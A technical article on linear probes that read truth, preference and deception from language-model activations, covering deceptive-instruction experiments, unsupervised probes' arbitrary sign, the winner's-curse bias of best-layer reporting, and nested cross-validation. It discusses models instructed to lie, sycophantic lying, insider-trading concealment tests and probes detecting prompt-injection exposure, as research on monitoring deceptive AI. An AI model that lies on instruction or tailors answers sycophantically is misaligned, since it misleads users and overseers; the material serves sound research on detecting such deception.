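The predictions already had a correlation of about 0.6 with the preference scores at layer 2, and at the end of the user's turn this rose to 0.825 at layer 32. The directions fell into two loose groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and the other from layers 29 to 59, and the two groups were nearly perpendicular. Within the later group, all pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and those from neighbouring layers had at least 0.8.

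The transfer test showed the same division between early and late layers. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at one layer predicted preferences from another layer's activations nearly as well as a probe trained at that other layer. Probes transferred between the early and late layers did much worse. Gilg and colleagues describe the preference vector as stable across most of the network. That description fits the late layers but not the early ones, where preferences can already be read along other directions.

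Their work also shows how cosine alone can mislead. They trained a separate probe for each of seven characters the model played. The probes' directions at layer 32 had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet a probe trained on one character predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44.

The same preference probe also gave true and false statements clearly different scores, so it is plausible that late truth directions are also interchangeable between layers. But preference and truth are different properties, so confirming this would need the same transfer test with truth probes.

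### Instructions to deceive

An instruction to lie changes the answer that a model is supposed to give but, unlike negation, doesn't change whether the statement is true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label the same factual statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. With the truthful instruction, Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% of affirmative statements and 93% of negated ones correctly. With the deceptive instruction, those figures fell to 10% and 32%, so the model followed the instruction to lie less consistently when the statement was negated.

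One study trained separate probes for each of three instructions, at every layer, to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B under all three. The researchers took this as evidence that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer.

High probe accuracy under the deceptive instruction does not show whether the activations represent the truth or the planned answer. The required answer is always the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts one perfectly also predicts the other once its sign is reversed. To tell them apart, one could train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it, unchanged, under the deceptive one. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the probe still follows the truth, and one near 0 that it follows the planned answer. In a similar test in Jayabahu's secret-bit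 game, the reading inverted.

Long and colleagues also compared activations under different instructions using sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral instructions stayed similar throughout, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The pattern held for simple statements about cities and for a noisier collection of general claims.

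This is good evidence that the instruction strongly affects the middle layers, but weaker evidence that the truth direction flips there, because an average over a whole dataset mixes true and false statements. If the word "deceptive" shifted every activation by the same amount, the averages would move apart but the direction from false to true would not change. A few features were active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other, but a feature that detects the instruction would do the same.

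### Unsupervised probes and the arbitrary sign

Labels tell an ordinary truth probe which end of its direction means "true". Some methods do without labels, and these leave the sign undetermined. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each statement it uses two versions, one followed by "Yes" and one by "No", and the probe gives them scores p⁺ and p⁻ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

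(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. Two scores of 0.5 also add up to 1, so the second term pushes one of the scores towards 0.

Suppose a probe gives a true statement p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1. The loss is 0 + 0.01. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant changes each score p to 1 − p, giving 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is again 0.01. The same holds whenever the two scores add up to 1. The method can find an axis that separates the "Yes" and "No" versions, but it can't determine which end is "true". The axis may not concern truth at all, since any property that reverses between the two versions could satisfy the loss.

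In a sweep over layers, the sign of a probe's scores can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to the model. If training at each layer starts from random weights, the probe at layer 14 may give high scores to true statements while the probe at layer 15 gives them to false ones. A researcher needs some labelled statements from outside the test set to determine whether high scores mean true or false at each layer.

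An arbitrary sign is much easier to correct than inversion on negated statements. If a CCS probe has the wrong sign, reversing it corrects all its readings. But a probe trained on affirmative statements at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B classifies affirmative statements correctly and negated ones incorrectly, so reversing it just moves the errors to the affirmative statements. The labelled statements used to set a probe's sign should therefore include both kinds, since neither kind alone would reveal the inversion.

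Reversing a score also assumes that "true" and "false" are opposite ends of one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* by finding separate directions for "is true" and "is false" at the best-performing layer of each of 16 models. The two directions were not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" at those layers is not quite the same as a high score for "false". The directions were less opposed for the method that generalised better.

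### Layer-wise measures of polarity

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) introduces PA-CCS, which extends CCS with two measures of whether a layer treats opposing statements consistently. The statements contrast harmful claims with safe ones, such as a demeaning stereotype and its denial, so the results concern harmfulness rather than truth.

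Each pair yields four scores: p⁺ and p⁻ for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ for the harmful one. The measures are

Polar consistency = ½[(p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)²] × sign(p⁺ − q⁺) × sign(q⁻ − p⁻)

Contradiction index = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

A consistent probe should score "Yes" to the safe statement about the same as "No" to the harmful one, which makes polar consistency small and positive. Polar consistency turns negative when the probe favours opposite sides in the "Yes" and "No" versions. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

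Neither polar consistency nor the contradiction index reveals the sign of a probe's reading. In the paper's simulated examples, a probe that favours the safe statement has a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17, while one that favours the harmful statement has 0.003 and 0.20. Reversing the scores doesn't change polar consistency, and it doesn't change the contradiction index either if each "Yes" and "No" pair adds up to 1.

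Sadiekh and colleagues computed polar consistency and the contradiction index at every layer of 16 models. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed polar consistency by an average of 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32. The changes were much smaller when they compared negated pairs with a dataset that also included reworded pairs. The probes were therefore responding to negation itself, at least in the layers where accuracy was high enough to include.

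Even the larger models' layers with at least 75% accuracy were far from fully consistent, with a median contradiction index of 0.41. A probe that gave every statement a score of 0.5 would have an index of 0.5, but its polar consistency would be 0, close to the value for a perfectly consistent probe. A low polar consistency is therefore weak evidence of a consistent probe unless the layer's accuracy is also high.

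## Why the best of many layers overstates accuracy

A layer's test score depends partly on luck because it is measured on a limited number of statements. The highest score in a sweep is usually inflated by luck, so that layer's probe will tend to do worse on new statements. Selection optimism is the amount by which the best layer's score on the evaluation data exceeds the score of a layer chosen without those data.

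Researchers described this effect long before truth probes existed. Economists call it the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the winner is probably the one that overestimated its value the most. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, attributed three common failures of learning algorithms, including overfitting, to picking the highest of many scores without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that this bias can be as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms. Di Cicco cites their paper as a reason not to choose a probe's layer by its test score.

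### The expected excess

Suppose that the probes at k layers all have the same true accuracy p, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar statements. On a test set of n statements, the measured accuracy at layer i is

âᵢ = p + eᵢ

The sampling error eᵢ averages zero over many possible test sets. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Because p is the same everywhere, the layer with the highest measured accuracy is simply the one with the largest error.

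Errors at different layers tend to go up and down together. If they are roughly normal and every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ, each error splits into two parts:

eᵢ = σ(√ρ · z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · zᵢ)

Here z₀ is luck that all the layers share, such as an unusually easy test set, and zᵢ is luck specific to layer i. Each z is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part changes every score by the same amount, so it cannot affect which layer wins, and on average it is zero. That leaves the largest of the k individual parts:

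expected excess = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With independent errors this becomes σ · m_k, which is also the formula that Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives for the winner's overestimate in an auction.

If ten layers each have a true accuracy of 0.85 and the test set has 200 statements, σ is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and m₁₀ is about 1.54. With independent errors, the best layer's score is 3.9 points too high on average. A researcher would typically report about 0.89, although every layer's true accuracy is 0.85. If ρ is 0.8, the excess is 1.7 points. With 2,000 statements and independent errors, the excess is 1.2 points. The table gives the excess in points for other numbers of layers.

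| Layers (k) | m_k | 200 statements, ρ = 0 | 200 statements, ρ = 0.8 | 2,000 statements, ρ = 0 | 2,000 statements, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The excess depends less on the number of layers than on the number of statements. Going from 10 layers to 50 raises it by less than half, while using ten times as many statements cuts it by more than two thirds.

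### Correlated errors and small test sets

Probes on neighbouring layers make correlated errors, partly because they are trained and tested on the same statements. Many of them are likely to misclassify an obscure or ambiguous test statement. And because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the activations at layer 15 are usually similar to those at layer 14.

A researcher can check the correlation by counting disagreements. If two probes with the same accuracy p give different verdicts on a share d of the test statements, then

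ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 means that two layers disagree on about 10 of the 200 statements. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 51, which seems very unlikely for adjacent layers. Real correlations are higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones, so the expected excess falls between the values that the formula gives for the highest and lowest correlations.

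*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measures how much shared test items reduce this overstatement. It compares eight ways of prompting and sampling from one language model, using 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When all eight set-ups answered the same 64 questions, the top score was on average 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best set-up. When each set-up had its own eight questions, the gap was 18.87 points. The smaller question sets explain only part of this increase, because using an eighth of the questions makes each score's standard error (σ) about 2.8 times larger, while the gap grew by a factor of 6.1. Layer sweeps normally test every layer on the same statements, so they already have this advantage.

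The paper also proves an upper limit that doesn't require errors to be normally distributed. As long as no two layers' errors are negatively correlated, the excess is at most (k − 1)/k times the square root of the summed error variances. For ten layers and 200 statements, that is 7.2 points. The limit is usually far above the actual excess. In the middle half of the experiments with shared items, it was 4.5 to 11.7 times as large.

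Small test sets are the main danger because the excess in accuracy shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows how the excess correct answers build up. For large test sets, the leading layer's excess reaches about half its final size in the first quarter of the items. In the example with ten independent layers, the luckiest layer has about 4 more correct answers than its true accuracy would give after 50 statements (7.8% of the set) and about 8 more after 200 (3.9%).

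Realistic lies are often scarce enough for this overstatement to matter. Bürger and colleagues had 104 hand-sorted role-play replies. They did not use them to choose a layer, but doing so would have been risky. If ten layers each had a true accuracy of 85%, the best score on 104 replies would exceed that by an average of 2.4 percentage points if the layers' errors had a correlation of 0.8, and by 5.4 points if the errors were independent.

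The normal approximation fails when accuracy is close to 100%, because a probe with a true accuracy of 99% can score at most 1 point too high. Viakhirev and colleagues saw this effect in three sets of classifiers, all with accuracies above 95%. With eight test items per classifier, a normal model predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4.

### Unequal layers and wider searches

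Layers usually differ in true accuracy, and de la Pena and colleagues prove that such differences can only reduce the excess. A layer that is far behind the leader has little chance of winning by luck. Arbuzov gives a formula for this case, which for independent errors is

expected excess = σ · √(1 − λ) · m_k

where λ is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. If the true accuracies vary as much as the sampling errors do, λ is 0.5, and the excess in the ten-layer example falls from 3.9 to 2.7 points.

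That formula assumes normally distributed true accuracies, which is a poor fit when accuracy rises across the layers and then levels off. In that case, it is more useful for k to count only the layers that could plausibly score highest. If a 32-layer model has 10 nearly tied layers in the middle and the rest are much worse, k is closer to 10 than to 32.

When layers differ in true accuracy, a researcher can also lose accuracy by choosing the wrong one. In the test with 64 shared questions, the winning set-up's true accuracy was on average 0.44 points below the best set-up's, so its reported score was about 3.5 points above its own true accuracy. Choosing a layer on separate data gives an unbiased score for that layer, but a better layer may still have been missed.

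Researchers rarely vary only the layer. Combining 32 layers with three token positions, three probe types and five regularisation strengths gives 1,440 candidates. If their errors were independent, m_k would rise from 2.07 to about 3.3, making the excess roughly 60% larger than for layers alone. The real increase is probably smaller, because a slight change in regularisation strength often produces almost the same probe. Changing the token position makes more of a difference, since the probe is then applied to a different vector.

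Ying and colleagues ran a search of this kind on Llama-3.3-70B. They first found the five layers with the best average transfer between their types of truth. At those layers they compared three probe types, each with three ways of using the tokens, or 45 combinations in all. For the other models, they kept the best probe type and token method and reported the best-performing layer. They tuned on transfer scores from the same dataset, so the best scores are probably somewhat too high. The comparison between base and chat models is less affected because both versions benefited from the same search.

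Picking a separate best layer for each dataset overstates accuracy more than picking one layer for all of them. If a researcher has five datasets of 200 statements each and ten equally good layers with independent errors, choosing the layer with the highest average accuracy makes that average 1.7 points too high. Choosing the best layer for each dataset makes every score, and therefore the average, 3.9 points too high, because less of the luck cancels out across datasets. The resulting table also does not describe any single probe that a person could use on a statement of unknown origin. Readers may also conclude that different kinds of statement have different best layers when the differences are only noise.

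Selection can also distort comparisons between methods. A probe type whose accuracy varies erratically from layer to layer gains more from best-layer reporting than one whose accuracy changes smoothly. Cawley and Talbot found a similar effect in a widely used evaluation procedure, which tuned classifiers on the first five splits of a dataset and then applied the median settings to every split. One classifier tuned this way looked significantly better than two others that were re-tuned on every split. When all three were re-tuned on every split, the difference was not significant.

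Picking the best layer also favors deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from. With 200 statements and a correlation of 0.8, an 80-layer model gains about half a point more than a 26-layer one. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by probing 12 evenly spaced layers in each of its 16 models, whatever their depth.

### Three ways to report an inflated score

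The most direct mistake is to choose the layer on the test set and report its score on that same set. Researchers can do this even when they carefully keep test data out of training. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an AI agent has read text containing planted instructions. The paper picks the best layer using tasks and attacks that were absent from training, but it labels the result a descriptive maximum, not the score of a tested method for choosing a layer. For practical use, it recommends choosing the layer on a small, separate set of labelled examples.

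The size of the error varies. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average.

Another mistake is to choose the layer on validation data, as one should, but then report that layer's validation score, which is also a maximum over many layers. This mistake is easy to make with cross-validation, a common method for small datasets. The researcher divides the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. The average score is fair for a layer fixed in advance, but it tends to overstate the accuracy of a layer chosen for having the highest average.

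Varma and Simon (2006) demonstrated this on pure noise in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples split equally between two classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. Having so few samples and so many features makes this similar to a small probing study. Every classifier's true error rate was 50%, which tests on 20,000 new samples confirmed. But when they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, the lowest cross-validated error rate averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another.

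They also give a simple reason to expect the bias. Suppose each of k equally good settings has a 50% chance of appearing better than it is. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, or 99.9% for ten settings.

The correct approach is to use the cross-validation score only to choose the layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among all 32 layers by cross-validated AUROC within the training data, then reports scores from datasets that had no part in the choice.

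The hardest mistake to detect is an unrecorded choice of layer. A researcher might run a quick sweep on all the data, notice that layer 14 looks good, and later write only that the probe uses layer 14. Readers would assume the layer was fixed in advance and couldn't tell how many others were tried. Cawley and Talbot describe the same habit in machine learning, where researchers often do an initial round of tuning as part of a "preliminary study". They compared tuning once on all the data with tuning afresh inside each cross-validation fold, using 13 standard datasets. Tuning once gave a lower measured error rate on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though the classifier had only two settings to tune.

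Copying a layer from an earlier paper is safe only if that paper did not choose it using the same test statements. Otherwise, the earlier selection also biases the new result. One protection is to write down the analysis before seeing the results. Acharya and colleagues, who studied how models represent the letters in words, recorded their decision criteria before the relevant data existed. They would claim that the gap between probes and the models' own answers narrows in larger models only if the correlation was at least 0.4 in absolute value. It was 0.31, so they dropped the claim.

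### Nested cross-validation

With plenty of data, separate validation and test sets solve the problem. With only a few hundred statements, both sets are small, so the choice of layer is unreliable and the reported score is imprecise. Nested cross-validation uses every statement for both choosing a layer and testing the choice, but never for both in the same round. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, trace the idea to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who in 1974 distinguished between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

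1. Divide the statements into five outer folds, keeping all versions of the same statement together.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining statements into five inner folds. At every layer, run ordinary cross-validation on these inner folds.
4. Choose the layer with the highest average score, and train a new probe there on all the statements outside the set-aside fold.
5. Score that probe once on the set-aside fold.
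6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

To get a probe for actual use, the researcher then repeats the selection in steps 3 and 4 on the full dataset. The nested score estimates how well this whole procedure works, including its tendency to pick a layer that scored well by chance. On Varma and Simon's noise data, the nested estimate of error averaged 54.2% for the classifier whose error had appeared to be 37.8%. The nested estimate slightly overstates the error because each round trains on fewer samples than the final classifier does.

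The selected layer may differ between outer folds. Across Di Cicco's 50 outer splits, the procedure selected layer 30 in 16, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, with the rest spread over the other five layers. The nested AUROC of 0.881 therefore measures the performance of the selection procedure, not that of layer 30. The spread also shows that there was little evidence for preferring one of these layers to another. Krstajic and colleagues recommend repeating the whole process with new random splits, since a single run can be misleading, and reporting the lowest, highest and average results.

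Most of the work is in fitting probes, because the researcher can run the language model once and store the activations. A simple sweep over 32 layers requires 32 fits. The six steps above require 805: five outer folds, each with 160 inner fits and one final fit. Di Cicco also tuned the regularisation, so the 50 splits over eight layers took 10,050 fits. These numbers are manageable for linear probes on a few hundred examples. Krstajic and colleagues used ten folds and 50 repetitions in both the inner and outer loops, which would require about eight million fits for 32 layers.

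Some versions that need less computation separate the data less strictly. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three folds and, for each test fold, chose the layer that scored best on the other two. But the probes that produced those scores had been trained partly on the test fold, so the choice was not fully independent of it. They acknowledge this and report that choosing the layer directly on the test scores would have raised any task's average accuracy by at most 0.019.

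Nested cross-validation also corrects only for choices made inside the inner loop. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses it to check probes for correct answers. The check is meant to cover both the layer and the number of dimensions the probe uses, but the inner loop, as described, searches only over dimensions. If researchers choose the layer beforehand using all the data, the outer score can still be too high.

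The uncertainty around a nested score is harder to estimate than the score itself. Because the folds reuse the same statements, their results are not independent. *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow, missing the true error two to three times as often as they should. The paper proposes a correction, also called nested cross-validation, that computes intervals rather than choosing a layer. In Di Cicco's study, the ±0.008 comes from 50 overlapping splits of the same 444 tasks, so it probably understates the uncertainty about new tasks.

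Finally, nested cross-validation estimates accuracy on data similar to the data it was run on, so it doesn't show which layer will work best on unfamiliar data. On a dataset of affirmative statements about cities, the procedure could choose layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B and give a correct estimate of near-perfect accuracy, even though the probe at that layer tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

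## How large the overstatement is in published measurements

In published measurements, choosing a layer on the test data usually raises the reported score by about 0.01 or 0.02. The overstatement can be ten times larger when the test set is small and its items come from only a few people. The most direct measurements come from a study of brain recordings and a study of spelling, neither of which tested truth or lie-detection probes. Published scores allow rougher estimates for probes of truth or correctness.

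### Brain recordings and spelling

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* covers six models of EEG, the electrical activity that scalp electrodes record. The researchers tested each model on three datasets, once with its trained weights and once with random ones, for 36 cases in total. In each case, they trained a probe at every stage of the network. They compared the best test score from any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on separate validation data.

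A few large gaps account for most of the 0.034 average mentioned earlier. Half the gaps are below 0.017, and ten are zero because the stage chosen on the validation data was also the best on the test data. Averaging by dataset shows where the large gaps are. Gaps are measured in AUROC, except for BCI IV 2a, where they are measured in accuracy.

| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Test items | Average gap | Largest gap |
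|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Whether a person has Alzheimer's disease | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | Which of four movements a person is imagining | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | Which of two movements a person is imagining | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total. Its small test set of 159 items is part of the reason, but would not normally produce gaps this large. If the items were independent and evenly split between the two classes, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.025. The highest AUROC among twelve equally good layers would then be about 0.04 too high, even if the layers' errors were independent.

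The APAVA items are five-second windows cut from the recordings of only four people. A stage that happens to suit one person's recording classifies many windows correctly at once, so the test set provides much less information than 159 separate people would.

The validation set also has only 157 windows, so selecting on it can lead to a stage that is actually worse. The measured gap therefore reflects both a test-selected score that is too high and a validation-selected stage that may be worse than the best available. For one model, LUNA, several stages had nearly equal validation scores on APAVA, and different stages were selected in two runs. The apparent benefit of training over random weights was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

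A test set with few people does not always produce a large gap. BCI IV 2a has only two people in its test set, but no model's best stage scored above 0.343 on it, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The stages' scores could not differ much, so picking the wrong stage lowered the score only slightly.

Even a modest overstatement can change which layer appears better. In 9 of the 36 cases, an earlier stage appeared to beat the network's output when the researchers chose it on test data, but the stage they chose on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output. For the LuMamba model on APAVA, choosing on validation data turned a lead of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.139.

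Selecting on the test set makes this mistake likely because the output is one of the candidates, so the best candidate can never score lower than the output. The same problem affects any claim that a truth probe works better at a middle layer than at the last one, if the researcher picked the middle layer by its test score.

Some of the leads were real, since the validation-selected stage still beat the output by more than 0.01 in 11 cases. The largest lead was 0.202, but the same network with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so most of that advantage came from the network's design rather than its training.

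The gaps in the spelling study are smaller. Acharya and colleagues trained probes for eleven tasks, such as identifying a word's last letter, at 12 layers in each of 16 language models. Depending on the task, accuracy at the best layer was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than at a layer chosen using other words. These figures are averages over the 16 models, so they are comparable to the dataset averages in the table, not to the single worst case of 0.191.

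Test size explains much of the difference. Each spelling task had about 800 examples, and no word appeared in both the training and test data. For twelve equally good layers with an accuracy of 80%, the formula in the previous section predicts an excess of 0.023 if the layers' errors are independent and 0.010 if their correlation is 0.8. The measured gaps are about that size or smaller. Some may be slightly too small because the probes used to choose a layer had seen part of the test fold.

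The number of layers explains little. Acharya and colleagues used 12, and the EEG researchers probed 12 stages of their own model. Deeper language models did not show larger gaps either. Before collecting the data, Acharya and colleagues decided to restate their preliminary results if the average gap exceeded 0.03 and its correlation with model depth exceeded 0.5. Neither condition was met, and the correlation was negative on most tasks.

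The statistics of picking a maximum are the same for truth probes, so a similar excess is likely with a similar number of independent test items. However, the amount by which layers vary in real accuracy and the correlation between their errors could differ.

### Probes for correct code and correct answers

Di Cicco reported a nested AUROC of 0.881 for predicting correct code. The best layer in an ordinary cross-validated sweep scored 0.878, which suggests that picking the best layer did not inflate scores much.

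This comparison probably understates the effect of selection. The cross-validated probes were trained on fewer tasks, about 284 compared with 355 for the probes in the outer test, which would tend to lower their scores. Scores at the eight layers also differed by only 0.005, so the choice of layer could make little difference. The result is good evidence that the 0.881 does not depend on a lucky choice of layer, but weaker evidence about the effect of selection in sweeps that cover a whole network.

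*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison for truth probes, because the model reads a proposed answer and the probe scores whether it is correct. The researchers used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each model, they built a difference-of-means probe from 50 training questions and used it to pick the highest-scoring answer to each test question. They compared several layers between 60% and 90% of the model's depth, used a fifth of the test questions to choose one, and reported its accuracy on the rest.

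For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, this procedure chose layer 9, with an accuracy of 44.7%. But in a sweep over 500 questions, layer 12 scored 53.2% and layer 9 scored 44.2%. If these results are taken at face value, reporting the best layer instead of the one chosen on the validation questions would have raised the accuracy by about nine points.

The 53.2% is probably an error, though. When Armstrong and colleagues picked the *lowest*-scoring answer at layer 12, they were right 54.0% of the time. A correct answer can't have both the highest and the lowest score unless all the answers are tied, so the two rates should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 107.2%. Many tied scores or a fault in the code could produce this result. The nearest other layers tested, 11 and 14, scored 40.2% and 38.4%, so they don't suggest a peak around layer 12.

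Armstrong and colleagues instead attribute the result to a peculiarity in how this model represents answers at that depth. But if the layer really were nine points better, it should usually have scored highest on the validation questions too. A fifth of the benchmark's 1,172 questions is about 234, so each layer's accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The result is therefore poor evidence that validation leads to bad layer choices, and it does not measure selection optimism. The figures may also have changed, since they come from an early version of the paper, which has since appeared under a different title.

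The results for the other models are more believable. For Gemma-2-2B, the chosen layer scored 67.6% on the 500 questions and the best layer scored 67.8%, a gap of 0.2 points. If some of those questions were also used to choose the layer, the real gap could be a little larger.

For two larger models, we can compare the chosen layer's validation score with its score on the remaining questions. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 82.5% to 80.0%, as expected if its validation score was partly luck, but Llama-3.1-8B rose from 56.0% to 59.0%. Choosing a layer by its validation score tends to inflate that score, but with about 234 questions, sampling error can outweigh this effect in any one model.

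### Which data the layer choice used

Reporting the best layer can inflate a score only if the same data was used to choose the layer and to compute the score. This may be true of some results in a paper and not others.

Ying and colleagues began their search on Llama-3.3-70B, described in the previous section, by testing logistic regression probes at every fifth layer, using activations averaged over the whole reply. They kept this kind of probe after comparing it with the alternatives, then tried six penalty strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴ and chose layer 33 with a penalty of 10⁻⁴. They tuned only on transfer scores between their five types of truth, and any inflation of those scores is probably small. Each type has about 1,200 statements or more, and an AUROC of 0.95 on that many has a standard error of about 0.0065. If 16 layers were equally good, the highest score among them would be about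 0.01 too high on a single pair of types, and averaging over many pairs reduces this further.

They did not use their other tests for tuning. These include sycophantic lying, a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to be dishonest, so that a true statement goes against what the user expects, and existing tests of deception, such as a scenario about concealing insider trading. Probes trained on the five types had AUROCs of about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Choosing the layer on the other dataset cannot have inflated these scores. It may even have lowered them, because a layer that works well for transfer between facts and fiction may not be the best for detecting sycophancy.

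The same reasoning applies to Ying and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on types of truth other than ethics detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.59 in the chat model. That difference is far larger than the likely effect of layer selection, and they did not choose the layer by its score on sycophancy.

Inflation is harder to rule out in Xiros and colleagues' study of whether maths problems have solutions. They report probe scores on a held-out validation split, at the layer with the highest probing performance. Their description of the method mentions no separate data for choosing that layer, so they probably used the same data to choose the layer and score the probe. That would be a mistake, because it treats a validation score as a test score.

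How much this matters depends on how many independent problems the split contains. The dataset has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable ones, but the unsolvable problems are altered versions of existing problems. Each response also contributes 20 token vectors. The number of items therefore overstates the independent evidence, as it does with the EEG windows.

Xiros and colleagues used the same layer for both of their probes, which limited their freedom to pick layers that scored well by chance. One probe predicted whether a problem is solvable, and the other predicted whether the model's response treats it as solvable. When the best layers for the two probes differed, they chose the one that worked most consistently across that family of models.

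Their main comparison is also less vulnerable than the individual scores because it compares two probes at the same layer. In all seven models, the model's stated view was easier to read than whether the problem was actually solvable. The AUROCs in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.844 and 0.655, a difference much too large for the choice of layer to explain. In the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B they were 0.850 and 0.824, which would be weak evidence on its own.

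### Layer choice compared with other choices

Other decisions can affect a lie detector's score much more than the layer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, trained 2,000 lie-detection probes on Gemma-2-9B to find out which decisions mattered most. In each training example, they put an honest or a deceptive instruction before a model reply containing a factual statement, and the probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe would respond to the instruction rather than to the truth of the completed statement.

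They varied the wording of the two instructions, the set of facts, the tokens used and the layer. They scored the probes on examples of deception held out from three benchmarks, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained.

| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions (the system prompt) | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% |
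| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The instructions explain 26 times as much variance in AUROC as the layer does. Variance is in squared units, so the typical effect of changing the instructions on AUROC itself was about five times that of changing the layer (√(70.6 / 2.7) ≈ 5.1).

The layer's share also depends on which layers they tried, and they tried only three (20, 25 and 31), all between the middle of this 42-layer model and about three quarters of the way through. Including early layers, where truth probes often do poorly, would probably have raised the share considerably. The unexplained part could also include combinations, such as a layer that works well with one instruction and badly with another. So the 2.7% supports only the claim that, within the range where probes usually work, moving the probe a few layers mattered much less than rewording the instructions.

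In Di Cicco's results, prompt length was correlated with success, so a probe could score above chance by detecting prompt length. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the activations lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. That drop of 0.039 is about eight times the difference in AUROC between the best and worst of the eight layers.

Natarajan and colleagues chose layer 20 because the choice of layer seemed to matter little, and then focused on the instructions. They wrote instruction pairs aimed at 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. On each dataset, the best of these probes beat one trained on a generic instruction to be honest or deceptive, with an average AUROC gain of 0.108.

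They picked the best instruction for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, so the selection problem applies here too. If the 16 specialised probes and the generic one were equally good, and so equally likely to come first, at least one specialised probe would still beat the generic one on 16/17 of datasets on average, or 94%. Finding a specialised probe that wins for each of the ten datasets is therefore weak evidence that specialised instructions help.

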